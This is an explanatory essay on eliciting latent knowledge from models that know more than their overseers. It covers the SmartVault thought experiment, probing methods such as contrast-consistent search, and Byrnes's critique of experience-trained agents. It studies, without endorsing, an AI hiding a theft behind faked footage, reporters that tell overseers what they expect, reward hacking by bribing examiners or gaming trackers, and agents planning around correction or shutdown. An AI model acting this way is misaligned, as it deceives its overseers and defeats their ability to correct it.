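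## What follows for alignment when a model knows more than its overseers?

Suppose a model trained on the biology of 1955 had correctly inferred that humans have 46 chromosomes. Biologists of the time believed the number was 48, so if they had scored the model's answers, they would have rewarded it for saying 48. This is a problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because much of that work relies on people judging what a model says. When a model has information that its judges lack, their scores can train it to withhold that information.

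### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault's defences are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system controls them. The system's predictor uses recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such footage.

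Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage looks the same in both cases, so people would approve of both. But the predictor must have taken the picture into account to predict the footage correctly. In this sense it "knows" about the theft, and the knowledge is latent because it affects the predictor's calculations without appearing on camera. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently clever plan might fool all of them, so the owners would be competing with their own security system.

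One approach is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can provide the training answers for simple scenes where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would fit these answers perfectly. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in the room, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator instead answers with what it predicts a person watching the footage would believe.

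| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can include only scenes like the first two, because people would mislabel the third. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, and adding more scenes of the same kind can't distinguish them.

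Labelling mistakes push training towards the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong because a glass copy of the diamond always fools them. The direct translator is right about every scene but matches only 980 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000.

It is unclear which reporter training on perfect labels would produce. The direct translator may be easier to learn, since the predictor already represents what is happening. But pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people write, so simulating a person's beliefs may also be easy to learn.

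### Why correct feedback may not be enough

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the SmartVault example, offered prizes for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and paid out $274,000, including honourable mentions. A proposal could win by overcoming the objections the centre had already published, but the centre then found a new objection to each main type of winning proposal.

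One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This seems to favour the direct translator, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. However, a reporter could vary its answers without being honest by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a viewer would consider possible.

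Developers could also penalise a reporter whose answers switch abruptly after a small change. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames and viewers notice nothing. The human simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft has hardly changed. But if the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to its internal state that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answer would then also switch abruptly and be penalised.

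These objections are imagined cases in which a method could fail, so they don't show how often it would fail in real models. The Alignment Research Center was looking for methods that would work even in the worst case.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general result. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the model considers most probable. A weather model that gives sunshine a 70 per cent chance is honest if it answers "sunny", even if it rains. Their result is that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed model is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a reasonable way to train honesty.

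Suppose the people or programs that score a model's answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A model that predicts their verdicts then scores exactly as well in training as an honest one, though the two may answer differently elsewhere. If nothing in the training method favors one over the other, it may produce either. If the scorers make mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, the result is worse, because every model that gets the best possible score predicts their verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

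The theorem proves only that such training can't guarantee an honest model, not that honest models are impossible, despite the paper's title. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, but nobody has shown that they reliably favour honest ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal calculations. It assumes that people and the model describe the world with the same variables. If a model represents cells with variables that have no human equivalent, even defining an honest answer is difficult.

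Some hidden facts can be observed later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope about one degree from the calculated position. Developers could record a model's answers and score them after a new measurement, as is done with forecasts. This helps only if the measurement eventually happens, and in the SmartVault example it may happen too late to prevent the loss of the diamond.

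### Looking for truth in a model's activations

If researchers can't tell from a model's answers whether it is honest, they can look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the goal as finding patterns in these numbers that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. A small classifier called a probe then turns the patterns into something people can read.

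To train an ordinary probe, researchers need examples with correct labels, which they don't have for questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced a method that doesn't need labels. The method, called contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They remove the average difference between the two sets, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is present. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", and training minimises

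loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, since the probe could otherwise bring the loss to zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 1.45. The method needs no labels and doesn't change the model's weights.

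A probe that gets every question backwards is also consistent, so researchers need some other way to tell which of its two groups of statements is true. A more serious objection is that many properties besides truth reverse when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". For the question "Do human cells have 48 chromosomes?", a probe that detected what most biologists believed in 1955 would give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. Its loss would be zero, even though it had found the answer a human simulator would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that once the method has removed the difference in wording, it picks up the next most prominent feature, which may not be the model's knowledge.

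Researchers can test for this failure by giving a model hidden knowledge and checking whether a probe finds it. These tests are useful, but they work only with facts the researchers already know. A probe that passes them could still report popular opinion on questions where the model knows more than any human.

Unsupervised elicitation, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses consistency to train the model itself. It searches for a set of labels that are consistent according to the model, meaning that the model can predict each label from the others, and developers then fine-tune the model on that set. Like the probe, this method avoids human labels, which helps when those labels are less accurate than the model's knowledge. But, as with deductive closure training, errors that people share can also be consistent with each other, and the training would reinforce them.

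### Treating what people write as evidence

A model could also treat a sentence in a textbook as an event that needs an explanation. The author may have written it because it is true, because they read it in another book, or to mislead readers. This is the idea behind Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own.

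The human chromosome count shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose a system initially considers 48 and 46 equally likely, and a careful count is twice as likely to give 48 if the true number is 48 as if it is 46. If 40 studies reached 48 independently, the odds in its favour would be 2^40 to 1, about a trillion to one. But if every study after the first would have reported 48 whatever the true number, because its authors expected 48, only the first count is evidence and the odds are 2 to 1. Painter's remark about his best cells might be four times as likely if the true number is 46 as if it is 48. That would change the odds to 2 to 4, so the system would assign 46 a probability of 67 per cent, although almost every text gives 48.

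The system's conclusion depends on how it explains people's mistakes. If it wrongly assumed that the 40 studies were independent, it would become nearly certain of the wrong number. The published texts alone may not be enough to tell why the studies agree, since the texts would be the same whether the studies were right or their authors had copied an expectation.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. If people train such a system by scoring its answers, it could learn to predict their judgments, as any other model could. A design that separates "this is true" from "someone wrote this" might avoid the problem by making training favour honest answers. Its developers would still have to show that the "this is true" statements match the facts where nobody can check them. This is necessary even if the system has no goals, because a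 person who asks it whether a plan is safe may act on the answer.

### What imitation does for a model's motives

Human text may be the reason today's chatbots behave roughly as considerate people do, even though it contains errors. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton's essay. He agrees that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement learning, but considers this much more dangerous than they do.

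Byrnes takes a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that it isn't hiding indifference to people, because pretraining shapes behaviour differently from learning by reward. In Byrnes's example, an agent that learns from rewards watches a man queue for ice cream. The agent can learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it has no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream, and no reason to respect the queue if pushing in works better. Pretraining on text that shows people waiting their turn makes a model more likely to do the same, whether or not the behaviour is rewarded.

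He cautions that unusual prompts can make models behave very differently, and he reports small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour in models trained with reinforcement learning for performance. His argument also assumes that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, so it becomes less reassuring as developers do more reinforcement learning.

Human motives are not always safe either, since people lie, cheat and seek power, and they write about all of it. Imitation also makes latent knowledge harder to extract, because a model trained on human text has learned a great deal about what people believe and what convinces them, and a human simulator depends on that knowledge. Learning from people may therefore give a system more familiar aims but also make its false answers more convincing.

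Another possible benefit of imitation is that models reason in language people can read. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and expect systems to discover more efficient ones through experience. They acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. Overseers would then have less evidence of how a model reaches its answers than they do now, even though written reasoning is an imperfect guide.

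### What an agent trained on experience would want

Byrnes mainly criticizes Silver and Sutton for never specifying a reward that would make a powerful agent care about people. He points out that their fitness assistant, rewarded partly for the user's steps, could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. These are cases of reward hacking, but the system can affect people outside the test.

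Byrnes pictures the plan for adjusting the reward through user feedback as a set of 100 weights, one for each measurement. A second learning system sets the weights according to whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. He argues that if every possible setting would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a clever way of choosing between settings doesn't help. Using the button itself as the reward would only give the agent a reason to control whoever presses it.

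He adds that an agent may not pursue its reward at all in new situations. Many such agents choose plans using a learned estimate of how good the results will be, and only receive the actual reward afterwards. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. An agent could likewise decide to change its own reward function, and by then it would be too late to correct its estimate. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that such failures will become a serious problem again in future systems because developers have to write reward functions in code, which can't express an intention the way ordinary language does.

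Silver and Sutton accept that agents working alone for long periods will give people fewer chances to intervene. But they argue that an agent that keeps learning could notice when it is causing distress and change its behaviour, which a fixed system can't do. Its reward could change too. In their example, signs of human concern would alter the goal of an agent told to make paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people adjust the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming the system.

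The SmartVault is a good test of this answer. Suppose an agent's reward combines the vault's sensor readings with the owner's satisfaction. If the agent lets a thief take the diamond and fakes the footage, the readings are good, the owner is happy and no one sends a correction. Everyone would notice running out of resources, but not a hidden theft. Correcting the reward therefore depends on knowledge that the agent has and its overseers lack.

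Byrnes also argues that a capable planner would expect people to correct it or switch it off, and would plan around this as it would any other obstacle. Such an agent might behave well until correction was no longer possible. Silver and Sutton suggest that slow experiments may hold such systems back, but an agent could learn much about software or mathematics without a laboratory.

This doesn't establish Byrnes's own forecast that, without new techniques, such agents would almost certainly be indifferent to people and only pretend to care. He gives no experiment, and his examples show how particular rewards can go wrong, not that every combination of measurements would. He expects that the usual approach of training an agent, watching what it does and fixing the problems will keep working for some time. He also thinks a suitable reward probably exists, since something in the human brain makes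 most people care about others, though nobody knows how to write that reward down. He does argue convincingly for the narrower point that Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't explain why a more capable agent would stay correctable.

Developers could limit the danger by rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. An agent would then have little reason to take control of anything to get more reward next year. Byrnes mentions MONA, a method studied at Google DeepMind, whose developers treat long-term strategies that people can't understand as a danger, whereas Silver and Sutton see such strategies as a main benefit of learning from experience. Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most capable systems probably need long-term goals, which is why he considers the problem so hard to avoid.

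### Learning from a model

People can also narrow the gap by learning what the model has learned. If biologists in 1955 had learned why the count of 48 was doubtful, they would have stopped penalising the answer 46. In the SmartVault example, an overseer who learns more can label more scenes correctly.

Chess shows that people can learn from a model that knows more than they do. AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, according to Silver and Sutton. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to chess grandmasters. The important test is whether players do better in positions they haven't seen, because they could memorise AlphaZero's moves without understanding them. A comparison with players who practise without the new concepts would also help, since practice alone may improve results. Chess is an unusually easy case, because a grandmaster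 can test an idea in the next game. It is harder to learn from a model's theory of a disease when nobody can quickly test it.

In mathematics, the amount to learn is growing faster than people can absorb it. Terence Tao discussed this in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his prediction of a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Tao argued that mathematicians should focus less on being first to solve a problem and more on what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining, reviewing and publishing proofs. He thinks the most valuable part is finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

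Several examples of this work appeared in the weeks after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett reports that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links parts of the argument to lines of the Lean code. Rubinstein followed his long explanation with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Models did much of the drafting, although Tao has called AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because models dwell on trivial points and hurry through interesting ones. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

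### Is a proof that nobody understands worth having?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that such a result lacks much of what makes proofs valuable. They say a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking someone else's word for it. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle they can check a proof for themselves. That requires a proof they can understand, with ideas they can share and use in further work, and no one can read 17 million lines of Lean in this way.

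De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why mathematicians can still rely on these proofs is that someone could, in principle, turn each one into a complete formal proof, which makes formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

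One reply is that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that the new proof confirms all the earlier results that assumed the hypothesis. A number theorist can now build on these results without reading the code.

Relying on Lean still requires trust, but in a procedure that strangers have tested rather than in the honesty of the person or company that announced the result. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, and several independent checkers accepted this proof. Hindustan Times contrasts Lean's strict logical rules with AI models like Claude, which work statistically.

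Writing a proof for human readers does not make it correct either. Masullo wrote his 940-page draft without AI, and readers could in principle follow it. Unlike the proof that nobody had read, it did not establish its conclusion. McBurnett reports that about 90 people later worked with AI agents to translate the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

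De Toffoli and Duede are still right that something is missing, because a mathematician who knows only that the Riemann hypothesis is true can't tell which other problems the ideas in its proof might solve. But the shorter versions and explanations suggest that this loss may be temporary, and Axiom Math has already extended the method. An unread proof can therefore contribute to new mathematics before people fully understand it, although the people using it may depend on models to learn what it contains.

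The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case for alignment, because mathematicians understood the statement and could reliably check it. The SmartVault's owner also understands the question "Is the diamond still there?", but has no equivalent of Lean to check the answer. If a model's most important knowledge involves concepts that people don't yet have, its overseers may not know what to ask.
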